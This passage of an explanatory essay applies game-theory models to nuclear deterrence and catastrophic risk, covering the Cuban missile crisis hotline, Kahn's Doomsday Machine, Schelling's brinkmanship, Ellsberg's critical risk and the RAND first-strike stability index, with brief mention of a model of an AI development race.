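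In that last figure, extinction counts as zero. If leaders instead count it as a loss of 100, a 1% risk lowers a cheat's expected payoff by 1 in every round, which cancels the 1 that each later round would otherwise bring. Cheating is then worth only 5 − 1 = 4, and even the impatient governments cooperate easily. But if the 1% risk comes from outside, the loss of 100 doesn't affect the choice, because a government faces it equally whether it cheats or not.

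Leaders have more reason to keep an arms agreement if they think it makes war less likely than if they think war will come whatever they do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of a race between two companies, which may also fit rival countries. Each company chooses how fast to develop a technology such as AI, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. There is no danger as long as neither company gets ahead of the safety research. Once one does, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can strike at any time. The companies' choices affect this risk, but that does not always restrain them. They race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but matching the pace of the safety research is. At levels in between, either can happen.

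Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. In the model's simplest version, with time units chosen so that a company racing alone would see its profits grow at a rate of 2, pacing becomes possible only when getting ahead of safety carries about a 39% chance of disaster per unit of time. Racing stops being an equilibrium only above about 63%. Between those figures, both companies would be better off pacing, but one that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses ground. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if each company can hide its progress for a while, pacing in much of this middle range survives only when the delay is short, because a long delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before the other responds.

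Cheating can have milder consequences than extinction. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) simulated players whose surroundings got worse when either of them defected. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other 1.8 in good conditions or 1.3 in bad ones. Players learned to cooperate when they could see which conditions they were in, but mostly defected when they could not, because the best cooperative strategy then available worked only if the benefit in good conditions was more than 2. Information does not always help, since in a slightly different version of the game, players cooperated a little more without it. But the first result suggests that a danger that grows when rivals defect may do little to encourage cooperation if they don't notice it growing.

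### Learning without a fatal mistake

Repetition also lets people find out that they were wrong. Bostrom argues that societies have learned to deal with most dangers this way, including earthquakes, epidemics, car accidents and nuclear reactor failures. They see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. With an existential catastrophe, Bostrom writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. Institutions and habits developed for smaller dangers may not suit this one, and people may struggle to take seriously a disaster that nobody has seen.

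Nobody could learn from the use of a weapon that ended humanity, but it is less clear how far this limit applies to the events leading up to it. Nuclear weapons have killed people, failed and surprised their designers many times without ending the world, and people learned something from each of these events. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 was unexpectedly powerful, and its designers corrected their physics as a result. The test also dropped fallout on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The fallout and the death did much to turn the public against open-air testing.

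Calculation can sometimes replace a trial, as it did with the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Climate modellers also rely on calculation to study nuclear winter. But the calculations for Castle Bravo were wrong, and the designers found out only because they could run the test and survive it. Climate modellers can check their models against smoke from forest fires, but at less than a thousandth of the scale of the worst war they simulate.

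Near misses are useful but hard to interpret, because the same event can be evidence that the safeguards worked or that everyone was lucky. They also tend to reveal one fault at a time. Engineers can learn about a radar from a false alarm, but they learn little about how radars, tired officers, cut cables and frightened presidents would interact in a severe crisis. People can therefore improve many parts of a nuclear system by trial and error without ever testing the whole system.

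Bostrom would replace trial and error with foresight, which also has a mixed record. He acknowledges that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. Avoiding every trial also has a drawback, because a government that is afraid to change its warning systems or chain of command will keep whatever faults they already have.

### What changed after the Cuban missile crisis

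The best-known case of learning from a near miss followed the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two governments came close to war and had trouble communicating. Steven Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes how messages between President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, went through ordinary diplomatic channels and sometimes took many hours. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one reflected Soviet intentions.

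A direct link between the two capitals was proposed as early as 1958, but the two governments set one up only after the Cuban missile crisis, and then in less than a year. The United States proposed it on 12 December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted the following April, and they signed an agreement on 20 June 1963. The hotline, a pair of teletype machines in Washington and Moscow, began work on 30 August. The agreement was the first on arms control between the two countries alone. It was also unusually easy to reach, I suspect because neither side could gain much advantage over the other from its terms.

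The test ban was harder to negotiate. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been in talks since 1958 but could not agree on how many inspections Moscow would allow on its territory to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that left out underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could mostly detect from a distance. Compliance no longer depended on trust or on-site inspections, which helped make the agreement enforceable, as one would expect in a repeated game. The treaty ended most of the fallout from the three countries' tests, but American and Soviet designers went on testing new warheads underground for nearly thirty years.

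It is hard to say how much of this was due to the crisis. An undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev, *Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), weighs it against other explanations, such as the balance of nuclear forces and the Soviet quarrel with China, and concludes that it was the crisis that made leaders reconsider their beliefs. The case for the crisis as the cause seems strongest for the hotline, which addressed a problem both leaders had just experienced. The test ban was due in large part to public anger about fallout, which had been growing since Castle Bravo.

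The two sides also learned lessons other than caution. Many Soviet officials seem to have concluded that they had been forced to back down because they had too few missiles, and the Soviet Union then built many more. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) found that the degree of learning differed across five areas, including the control of weapons, their spread to other countries and the stability of the arms race.

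The hotline then went through some trial and error. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides, their leaders exchanged twenty messages while they worked for a ceasefire. Some messages were reassuring. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used the line to threaten military action, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving an American fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that at this moment the hotline made the crisis worse.

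In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links and, in a separate agreement, set out when to use the line, for example to give notice of missile launches that the other side might misunderstand. They added fax machines in the 1980s and email in 2008. Other rivals, including the United States and China in 1998 and India and Pakistan in 2004, copied the idea without first going through a crisis like the Cuban one.

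Experts have doubted for decades that the American-Russian hotline, which is meant to help prevent or stop a nuclear war, would survive one. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might last through only "the most limited nuclear exchange", and the strategist Desmond Ball reached much the same conclusion in 1991. Engineers can test the equipment every day, and leaders have learned from crises how they might misuse it, but no one can find out whether leaders could still reach each other during a nuclear war unless one happens.

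## Does a worse outcome make deterrence stronger?

The arithmetic of deterrence suggests that it does. Suppose an attacker gains G if the victim gives in and loses D if the attack ends in disaster. If the attacker puts the probability of disaster at p, attacking is worth (1 − p)G − pD on average. A rational attacker holds back when that figure is below zero, which happens once

p > G / (G + D).

If the prize is worth 10 and the attacker would lose 100 in a disaster, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 9%. If the attacker would lose 10,000, the chance has to be below about 0.1%, which means the attacker has to be more than 99.9% sure of avoiding disaster.

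But the size of a threat may affect how likely the attacker thinks the victim is to carry it out. Suppose a victim threatens a loss of 100 and the attacker sees a 20% chance of suffering it. Attacking is then worth −12, so the attacker doesn't attack. If the victim threatens a loss of 10,000, and the attacker thinks there is only a 0.05% chance that anyone would do something so terrible, attacking is worth about 5.

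D also stands for what the attacker cares about losing, which may be much less than what the world would lose. If a leader already regards the destruction of their own country as the worst thing that could happen, the prospect of human extinction may add little to deterrence.

### The cone of mutual deterrence

The American strategist Bernard Brodie made the case for nuclear deterrence in 1946. As the political scientists Jacek Kugler and Frank Zagare recount in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (1990), Brodie thought countries could still fight a nuclear war but could no longer win one, so a firm commitment to retaliate would be enough to keep the peace for a long time.

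The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito later turned this idea into a model. In their model, each country has a level of damage above which it will not start a war, and a lower level below which it still considers war an option. Between the two levels is a range that Intriligator called "jittery deterrence", where a country isn't inclined to attack but nothing firmly stops it.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter either country, and every two missiles fired in a surprise attack destroy one enemy missile on average. If both countries have 150 missiles and one fires all of them, the victim has 75 left, which is too few. If both have 200, the victim has exactly 100 left. With 500 each, the victim has 250 left, enough to allow for some bad luck or a new enemy invention. But a country with 300 missiles could not deter a rival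 with 500, because it would have only 50 left after an attack. On a graph with one country's arsenal on each axis, the combinations in which each country can deter the other form a widening cone that starts at 200 missiles each.

Two countries that start with no nuclear weapons have to go through a dangerous period before they reach the cone of mutual deterrence. At first neither can deter the other, and then perhaps only one can, so peace depends on the stronger country choosing not to attack. According to Kugler and Zagare, Intriligator and Brito thought the United States and the Soviet Union did not get through this period until about 1974.

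Intriligator and Brito (1984) showed in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* that, in this model, an arms race could lead to peace and disarming could lead to war, depending on where the two countries started and finished. In the example above, two countries that cut their arsenals from 500 missiles to 150 would leave the cone. A good missile defence could also take them out of it, by stopping the missiles that survived an attack. A race for better weapons can also make crises more dangerous. If new guidance systems let each attacking missile destroy at least one of the enemy's, the two countries could never both be safe, however many missiles they built.

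Other modellers doubted that arms races were so useful. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986) describes two sets of alternative models, most of which suggest that an arms race is unlikely to produce a stable peace. In these models, almost complete disarmament can be dangerous if security depends on being able to hurt the enemy. But cutting both arsenals to moderate levels does not make war more likely and may make it less likely.

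Deterrence in Intriligator and Brito's model does not require a weapon that could end humanity. Once enough missiles would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return, more destructive power only adds to the safety margin. If 100 missiles will deter a country, a weapon that would kill everyone on Earth deters it for the same reason, but far more people would die if deterrence failed.

### Do leaders weigh the whole loss?

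Kugler and Zagare do not think the cone exists. They argue that if the way into it were so dangerous, someone would have attacked. The United States may have held back because it was fairly content with the world as it was. But the Soviet Union also did not attack China in the 1960s, when the two were bitter enemies and China had only a few nuclear weapons. They think Brodie's followers can explain this only by luck.

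Kugler and Zagare argue that leaders decide about war much as they did before 1945, by comparing what they might gain from a challenge with what they would get by leaving things as they are. Their argument builds on power transition theory, which holds that major wars are most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant power. About half of these transitions between major powers ended in a major war. Kugler and Zagare define nuclear parity as mutual vulnerability, so they see danger in the condition that Brodie's followers consider safest.

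In their model, each of two equal countries can accept the status quo or challenge it. Each most wants to win without a fight, then to keep the status quo, then to fight, and least wants to give in. This is the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here the leaders can think several moves ahead. If they judge each other accurately, they see that a challenge would meet resistance and leave both worse off, so neither makes one.

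Kugler and Zagare assume that a dissatisfied leader who likes taking risks exaggerates their own country's strength and expects the rival to back down. A cautious rival does back down, but any other rival resists, and war follows. They expect such wars to be rare, since most leaders probably dislike enormous risks and power transitions took up less than 5% of the previous hundred years. Even so, they conclude that peace depends more on leaders and political relationships than on the size of arsenals.

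Kugler and Zagare's model doesn't account for the size of the disaster, because it ranks the outcomes without measuring how much worse one is than another. War comes third whether it would mean losing a province or killing everyone on Earth. But the size of the disaster could change the ranking. Kugler and Zagare assume that equal rivals would rather fight than give in, while most leaders would presumably rather give in if fighting meant the end of humanity.

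Kugler and Zagare's point about overconfidence is stronger. A leader who is certain that a rival will back down puts p at zero, and then no disaster is large enough to deter. Few people are completely certain, though. With a prize of 10 and a possible loss of 100, a leader who is 95% sure will attack. With a possible loss of 10,000, even a leader who is 99% sure will not. A worse disaster therefore makes the mistake that worries Kugler and Zagare less likely, but cannot rule it out. The historical evidence does not settle how likely it remains, because in the major wars in their record no country had nuclear weapons except the United States in 1945.

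### The problem of a suicidal threat

If most leaders would rather give in than end the world, so would most of the leaders trying to deter them. Suppose a defender would lose 10 by conceding a disputed territory and 100 in a nuclear war. Once the attacker has moved, carrying out the threat makes no sense. Raising the loss from war to 10,000 makes the threat more frightening, but it also means the defender would lose a hundred times as much by carrying it out.

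Two countries with second-strike capabilities can each ensure that the other would lose more in any war than it could gain. These threats ought to cancel out, so it is hard to see why they would help either country win a dispute. Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes much of nuclear deterrence theory as an attempt to solve this problem.

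A nuclear threat is easier to believe when it is a threat to answer a nuclear attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), an essay on the economist who shaped American thinking about deterrence, points out that people may well retaliate out of revenge. It was much harder to believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany and which NATO could not defend. Even revenge would be harder to believe in if the weapon would kill everyone, because using it would also kill the defender's own survivors and billions of people in countries that had done nothing.

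Amadae (2015) argues in *Deterrence* that this problem helped push the United States towards plans for fighting and winning a nuclear war. Retaliating after deterrence had failed would serve no purpose except to kill enormous numbers of civilians, and few people could imagine Jimmy Carter, an unusually scrupulous president, ordering it. Yet in 1980 Carter approved a strategy of preparing to prevail in a long nuclear war. American planners hoped that an enemy would be more likely to believe a threat of retaliation if the retaliation had some military purpose.

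Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists other ways to make an implausible threat believable. The threatener can give up the ability to back down, or arrange to lose something valuable by backing down. They can also leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or seem irrational, as Ellsberg says Hitler did by actually being irrational.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

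A machine that retaliates by itself would be the most extreme way to give up the ability to back down. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described one in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. Air Force Magazine later reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn asked readers to imagine that the United States could spend about $10 billion to build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Engineers would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, the device would go off.

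Kahn thought the Doomsday Machine seemed ideal for deterring a direct attack, apart from problems such as coding errors. No Soviet leader could hope that an American president would hesitate, because the president would have no decision to make. The Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped found, lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does well on most of these but very badly on controllability.

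Kahn also considered using a Doomsday Machine to prevent lesser offences. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union and program the machine's computer to blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn called this the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. But the Soviet Union would rush to build its own, and the two countries would race to publish their codes first. These would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

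Kahn rejected all this mainly because deterrence might fail. The machine would then kill too many people, and nobody could stop it. Some people would find its construction more provoking than an attack. Kahn thought putting a human in charge would not help enough, because he doubted that governments would pay billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power to end the world. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions that amounted to surrender.

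A more reliable deterrent can still be a worse one. Suppose that in some crisis, ordinary forces leave a 2% chance of a nuclear attack that would kill 100 million people. A Doomsday Machine would cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%, including the chance of a malfunction, but the disaster would kill 8 billion people. The machine makes disaster twenty times less likely, yet expected deaths rise from 2 million to 8 million. It would reduce expected deaths only if it cut the chance below 0.025%, and that calculation doesn't count the people who might have lived later.

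Kahn had once worried that some colonel would try to order a Doomsday Machine, and was surprised at how unanimously people rejected the idea. Officials were more comfortable with what he called a Homicide Pact, in which each country would automatically destroy the other if attacked. He observed that politicians and practical men would rather be killed by the other side's weapons than by their own. Kahn thought the pact had many of the machine's faults in a milder form, and was more dangerous in one way, because people no longer found it bizarre. The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation.

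### Threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling, the economist discussed in the Arms Control Wonk essay, explained how leaders can threaten disaster without promising to choose it. A country can take a step, such as sending troops into a disputed city, after which leaders might lose control of events through an accident, a misunderstanding or the actions of a third party. Schelling summed up the threat as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." A leader who would never start a nuclear war over Berlin might still accept a 1% chance of one. Schelling thought NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe were useful because they made it more likely that a Soviet invasion would turn into a nuclear war, whether or not they could help win a battle.

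Strategists call this kind of bargaining brinkmanship. Each side can give in or hold out a little longer and accept a bit more danger, until one finds the risk too high or the disaster happens. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987) models a crisis as a series of these choices by two countries that could destroy each other. In this theory, a country's resolve is the largest risk of disaster it will accept to prevail. Resolve rises when the country cares more about winning or has more to lose by giving in, and falls as the possible disaster gets worse.

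Suppose the attacker gains 10 and the defender loses 30 if the defender gives in. The attacker's resolve is then 10 / (10 + D), which equals the deterrence threshold, and the defender's is 30 / D.

| Cost of disaster to each side | Largest risk the attacker will accept | Largest risk the defender will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.3% |

A worse disaster makes both countries more careful, but the defender will always accept about three times as much risk as the attacker. A worse disaster also doesn't reduce the expected loss that each country will accept. The defender will run a 30% risk of losing 100 or a 0.3% risk of losing 10,000, and the expected loss is 30 in both cases.

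Leaders will take this extra care only if they consider the larger disaster worse. If they value the loss of their own country at 1,000, and everyone else's death adds nothing to that figure, they will run the same risks with a weapon that would end humanity as with one that would destroy only the two countries in the dispute. The defender would then accept a 3% chance of human extinction for the sake of a territory.

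Powell shows that a crisis needs uncertainty as well as a conflict of interest. If both countries know which of them will accept more risk, the less willing one gains nothing by starting a contest it would have to abandon. A crisis happens when each thinks it may be the more determined. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) models a crisis in which neither side knows the other's resolve, and finds that the more resolved country does not always win. In *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, Hwang (2025) presents a model in which the country making demands uses brinkmanship when it is more risk-seeking than its opponent, but not when it is more risk-averse.

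Brinkmanship does not require leaders to be reckless. Powell cites a study of the Cuban missile crisis by the historian Marc Trachtenberg. According to the study, senior American officials believed that nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start it. They accepted some of this risk and deliberately used it to put pressure on the Soviet Union. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the same crisis as a game of chicken played over time, like two drivers heading towards each other, each waiting for the other to swerve.

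### When the risks are too large to use

In the table above, leaders can choose risks as small as they like. Real leaders may have only a few options, in which case a worse disaster can help the attacker.

In an example from Kenkel and Schram's *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (2024), a challenger considers moving against something that the defender values at 1. If the challenger moves, a mild response carries a 5% risk of war and otherwise secures 40% of the prize, while a firm response carries a 20% risk and otherwise secures 75%. For a defender who counts war as −2, the mild response is worth 0.28 and the firm one 0.20. For a more resolved defender who counts war as −1, they are worth 0.33 and 0.40. The more resolved defender therefore takes the bigger risk and does better on average, getting 0.40 rather than 0.28. Kenkel and Schram prove that this pattern holds across a wide class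 of contests of nerve, however the two sides bargain or bluff.

The challenger in the example does not know which kind of defender it faces. If the two kinds are equally likely, moving is worth 0.26 to it on average, so it moves.

In a variation on this example, war is worth −10 to both countries, and the defender can also give up the whole prize, an option that carries no risk and is worth 0. The mild response is worth −0.12 and the firm one −1.4, so the defender gives up. The challenger foresees this and takes everything. Making the disaster worse weakens deterrence here because the risks are still 5% and 20%. If the defender had a response with only a 0.5% risk, resisting would be worthwhile again.

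Much therefore depends on how precisely leaders can control the danger, and Schelling's method works only because they cannot control it fully. Nobody can tell a president whether a naval blockade carries a 5% or a 0.5% risk of nuclear war. Some Cold War analysts had a related worry about "too much stability". If both sides dreaded nuclear war enough, they thought, the Soviet Union might be able to attack Western Europe without facing a nuclear response.

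Ordinary military strength also affects how much risk a country runs. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) lets the challenger choose how much force to use. More force brings more military power but also more risk. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. Western countries faced a similar trade-off when they sent weapons to Ukraine. Kenkel and Schram point out that the weapons mattered mainly because they helped Ukraine fight, although sending them also carried some risk of a wider war.

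In such cases, the country more willing to fight a nuclear war may take the smaller risk. Kenkel and Schram give an example in which a strong defender can easily carry out a mild response, so it has little reason to go further. A weaker defender is less willing to fight a nuclear war, but the mild response takes it almost as much effort as the firm one, so it chooses the firm one and runs four times the risk. A country's behaviour in a crisis can therefore be a poor guide to how much it fears nuclear war.

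### When avoiding the brink removes the deterrent

*A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) shows that refusing to go near the brink can have drawbacks, even though brinkmanship is dangerous. In the paper's example, countries A and B can each escalate or de-escalate. If both escalate, either can then start a nuclear exchange, which cannot be undone. The table shows how each country ranks the outcomes, with 1 as the best.

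| Situation | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither escalates | 1 | 2 |
| Only A escalates | 3 | 3 |
| Only B escalates | 4 | 1 |
| Both escalate | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear exchange | 5 | 5 |

B would like to escalate alone, but A would escalate in response because A prefers that to letting B have its way. B likes mutual escalation less than the original peace, so B leaves things as they are.

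Kato then rules out the nuclear exchange and every situation one step away from it. If both countries follow this rule, they can never reach a nuclear exchange. But the rule also forbids A's response, the threat of which kept the peace, because it would leave both countries escalated and one step from the exchange. B can now escalate without fear of a response, so the original peace is no longer an equilibrium.

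The result depends partly on how the two countries handle conflicting intelligence about whether B can escalate at all. Kato tests four rules for turning such evidence into a yes or no. Two of them treat B's escalation as impossible, so B has no move to make and the peace survives. Under the other two, the peace breaks down only if countries may act on capabilities they are not sure about.

The example shows that a ban on every dangerous step can remove a deterrent, but it does not show that countries are safer if they keep the option of going to the brink of nuclear war. Kato's model has no probabilities, so it cannot be used to weigh B's gain against the chance that a confrontation would slip into nuclear war. Under the rule, A loses the dispute but everyone survives. That may be better than even a small chance of extinction, though B might then demand more. Kato also stresses that the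 rule protects the countries only if both keep to it, and nothing in the model makes them do so.

The example also gives A only one way to respond. Kato notes that deterrence can still work through threats that carry little risk of catastrophe, and a country whose troops could hold the disputed territory could make such a threat. NATO could not hold West Berlin, so it had to rely on Soviet fear that a fight there would get out of control.

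## When does fear of attack push a state to strike first?

Fear that a fight will get out of control can hold both sides back, but fear of being attacked can push them to strike first. Thomas Schelling compared the problem to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each might shoot because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing. Strategists call it preemption when a state attacks because it believes a rival is about to attack.

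Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two players' fears of attack could reinforce each other even if both players were rational and understood their predicament. If so, a small chance of attack might grow into a large one through a "multiplier" effect.

In an invented example of how fear of attack could push a state to strike first, two countries are in a crisis, and neither knows how nervous the other's leaders are. Each thinks the rival could have any of five kinds of leader.

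| Leader | Chance that the rival has this leader | Chance of attack if this leader and all those above strike |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in any case | 10% | 10% |
| Attacks if the risk of being attacked is above 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Attacks if it is above 20% | 20% | 45% |
| Attacks if it is above 40% | 25% | 70% |
| Attacks if it is above 60% | 30% | 100% |

Every leader sees at least a 10% risk of attack, because some leaders would attack in any case. That risk makes the most nervous leaders strike, which raises it to 25%. Slightly calmer leaders then strike too, and so on down the table, even though 90% of these leaders would have waited if they had felt safe. But if the most nervous leaders accepted a 12% risk, they would have no reason to strike, and the risk could stay at 10%.

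### Why a retaliatory force is hard to keep safe

Leaders have more reason to be nervous if a surprise attack could destroy their weapons. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that having bombs is different from having second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. He thought many eminent people in the 1950s were confusing the two when they played down the danger of surprise attack because two countries with hydrogen bombs would deter each other automatically.

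Wohlstetter wrote that if the Soviet Union attacked ten American bombers on the ground with 10,000 missile warheads, each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving, even in a very strong shelter far from the others. He was replying to a journalist who had written that such an attack would be insane even if the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. America's bombers flew about 31 hours a month, or 4% of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs, though many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready to fight.

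Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It must then survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. If 70% of the remaining force gets over each of the last five hurdles, only 17% of the original force destroys its targets. Fixing one weakness can create another. For example, scattering missiles on trucks makes them harder to destroy but makes accidents more likely.

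Wohlstetter was too pessimistic about the early 1960s, since satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had very few missiles able to reach the United States. But his argument did not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had. A large force that one attack could destroy is a poor deterrent, and it tempts its owner to use it before losing it.

### A threshold for striking first

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) worked out how sure a leader would have to be of an enemy attack before striking first made sense. He called this probability the "critical risk". Its derivation is simple and can include damage that any nuclear war would do to both sides, such as nuclear winter.

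Let C1 be what a country loses if it strikes first, C2 what it loses if its rival strikes first, and E the shared environmental cost of any war. Peace costs nothing. If the leader thinks the rival will attack with probability q, the two choices cost, on average:

strike first: C1 + E

wait: q × (C2 + E)

Striking first pays only if it costs less than waiting, which means

q > (C1 + E) / (C2 + E).

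The table uses C1 = 60 and C2 = 100.

| Shared cost (E) | Loss after striking first | Loss after being struck | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| 100 | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| 400 | 460 | 500 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 10,060 | 10,100 | 99.6% |

A larger shared loss makes a leader wait for much stronger evidence of an attack before striking. The most nervous leaders in the earlier example, who would strike at a risk of 8%, would wait until the risk reached about 82% if they also expected a shared loss of 400, so the chain of fear would never start. But a leader who is certain that an attack is coming expects the shared disaster either way, and still loses 40 points less by striking first, because the last two columns of losses always differ by 40.

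Ellsberg used the critical risk to criticise a plan to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would add a little to the damage the Soviet Union could expect in a war. But a Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy them, while an American surprise attack could use them all. Soviet leaders would therefore have more to lose by waiting, and their critical risk would fall, meaning that a lower perceived chance of American attack could lead them to strike first. Submarines have the opposite effect, because a first strike would not stop them from retaliating.

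The formula assumes that leaders can only launch an all-out strike or wait, that they go by the average outcome, and that the danger is over if the rival doesn't attack in this crisis. It also assumes that peace involves no loss, which may be wrong. If waiting would mean losing a conventional war, counted as a loss of 30, the threshold for striking first falls from 60% to 43% when there is no shared loss. When the shared loss is 400, it falls only from 92% to 91.5%.

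The assumption that the shared loss is the same however the war goes is more doubtful, because nuclear winter depends on how much burns. If a country could halve the shared loss from 400 to 200 by waiting and never retaliating, it would lose 300 if it were struck, compared with 460 if it struck first. It would then do better to wait even if it were certain of being attacked. But few governments would plan to absorb a nuclear attack without retaliating.

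The formula also adds the shared cost to the other losses, which is wrong for extinction, because no one would be left to suffer those other losses. If any war would certainly kill everyone, going first has no advantage, as in the "Doomsday" version of the using game. If there is only a 10% chance that war would kill everyone, an outcome the leader values at −1,000, the average losses are 154 for striking first and 190 for being struck. The threshold is then 81%, and going first still saves 36 points, so a weapon that only might end humanity leaves most of the motive to strike first.

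### The RAND stability index

Glenn Kent, an American air force general who later worked at RAND, thought that leaders in a crisis might compare the consequences of attacking with those of waiting and being attacked. He thought deterrence theorists were wrong to compare attacking with peace instead. Kent and David Thaler's 1989 RAND report *First-Strike Stability* sets out a way to measure the danger of a first strike, and Kent explained the method again in a memoir that RAND published in 2008.

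Their calculation starts with a simulated surprise attack on the enemy's nuclear forces. Strategists call this targeting of weapons and command systems, as opposed to cities, counterforce. The attacker begins with the most rewarding targets, such as submarines in port, then moves on to bombers on the ground and missiles in silos. Both sides fire what they have left at each other's people, industry and leaders. Kent and Thaler estimated that 2,000 weapons would destroy 80% of what the United States valued, but only about 55% of what the Soviet Union did, because Soviet targets were more spread out. They then worked out each side's cost:

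cost = share of own value destroyed + 0.3 × share of enemy value left undamaged.

A country that lost 70% and destroyed 70% would have a cost of 0.79. The index combines four of these costs:

(US cost of going first / US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first / Soviet cost of going second).

Each fraction equals Ellsberg's critical risk when peace involves no loss, so the index is the product of the two countries' thresholds. It runs from 0, when one side could strike first without loss, to 1, when neither would gain anything by going first. Suppose a first strike destroys 90% of the other side and retaliation destroys 50% of the attacker. Going first then carries a loss of 0.53 and going second a loss of 1.05, which gives an index of about 0.25. If the victim's weapons are safer, so that retaliation destroys 85% of the attacker, the index rises to about 0.87.

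Kent and Thaler found that the superpowers' forces in the late 1980s were fairly stable by this measure. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) had already concluded that merely cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and might reduce it, a finding less welcome to supporters of arms control. For instance, a country that scrapped some of its submarines without sending a larger share of the rest to sea would have fewer weapons that could survive an attack. They also found that cheating could improve stability, because if each side knew that the other had hidden some missiles but not where they were, it could not hope to destroy them. The researchers decided not to emphasise the finding about cheating.

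Missile defence could also make a first strike more tempting. Kent showed this with a hypothetical case in which each side can stop 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, the United States is left with 3,800 warheads, and Soviet defences can stop them all. If the United States strikes first, its attack on Soviet silos fails completely, and 3,200 Soviet warheads get through in return. The Soviet Union can therefore avoid damage in a missile war only by striking first. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that nationwide defences would generally make the superpowers' relationship less stable. When Kent showed a chart of the results to an official from the American missile defence programme, the official pointed to the least stable part and said that was where they wanted to be.

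China's buildup of its forces has revived the argument. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Peters (2026) argues that mutual vulnerability does not work among three equal nuclear powers, because any two could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. Peters favours missile defence and more options for offensive strikes. Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, had already extended this kind of analysis to every possible coalition of major nuclear powers. Two allies would have more warheads to fire at silos, but the extra warheads wouldn't help them find submarines, and each ally would have to trust the other not to hold back and let it take the retaliation alone.

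Kent's index leaves out climate damage, which both countries would share. On its scale, a cost of 1 is the loss of everything a country values. If climate damage adds 4 to each of the four costs in the unstable example, the index rises from 0.25 to 0.80.

### Would a first strike be suicidal?

Like Sagan, Robock and Toon (2012) argue in *Self-assured destruction* that nuclear winter could make an attack by either Russia or the United States suicidal. Scientists still dispute the climate effects, but even if Robock and Toon are right about them, their conclusion depends on whether the attacker's own explosions would be enough to cause the disaster.

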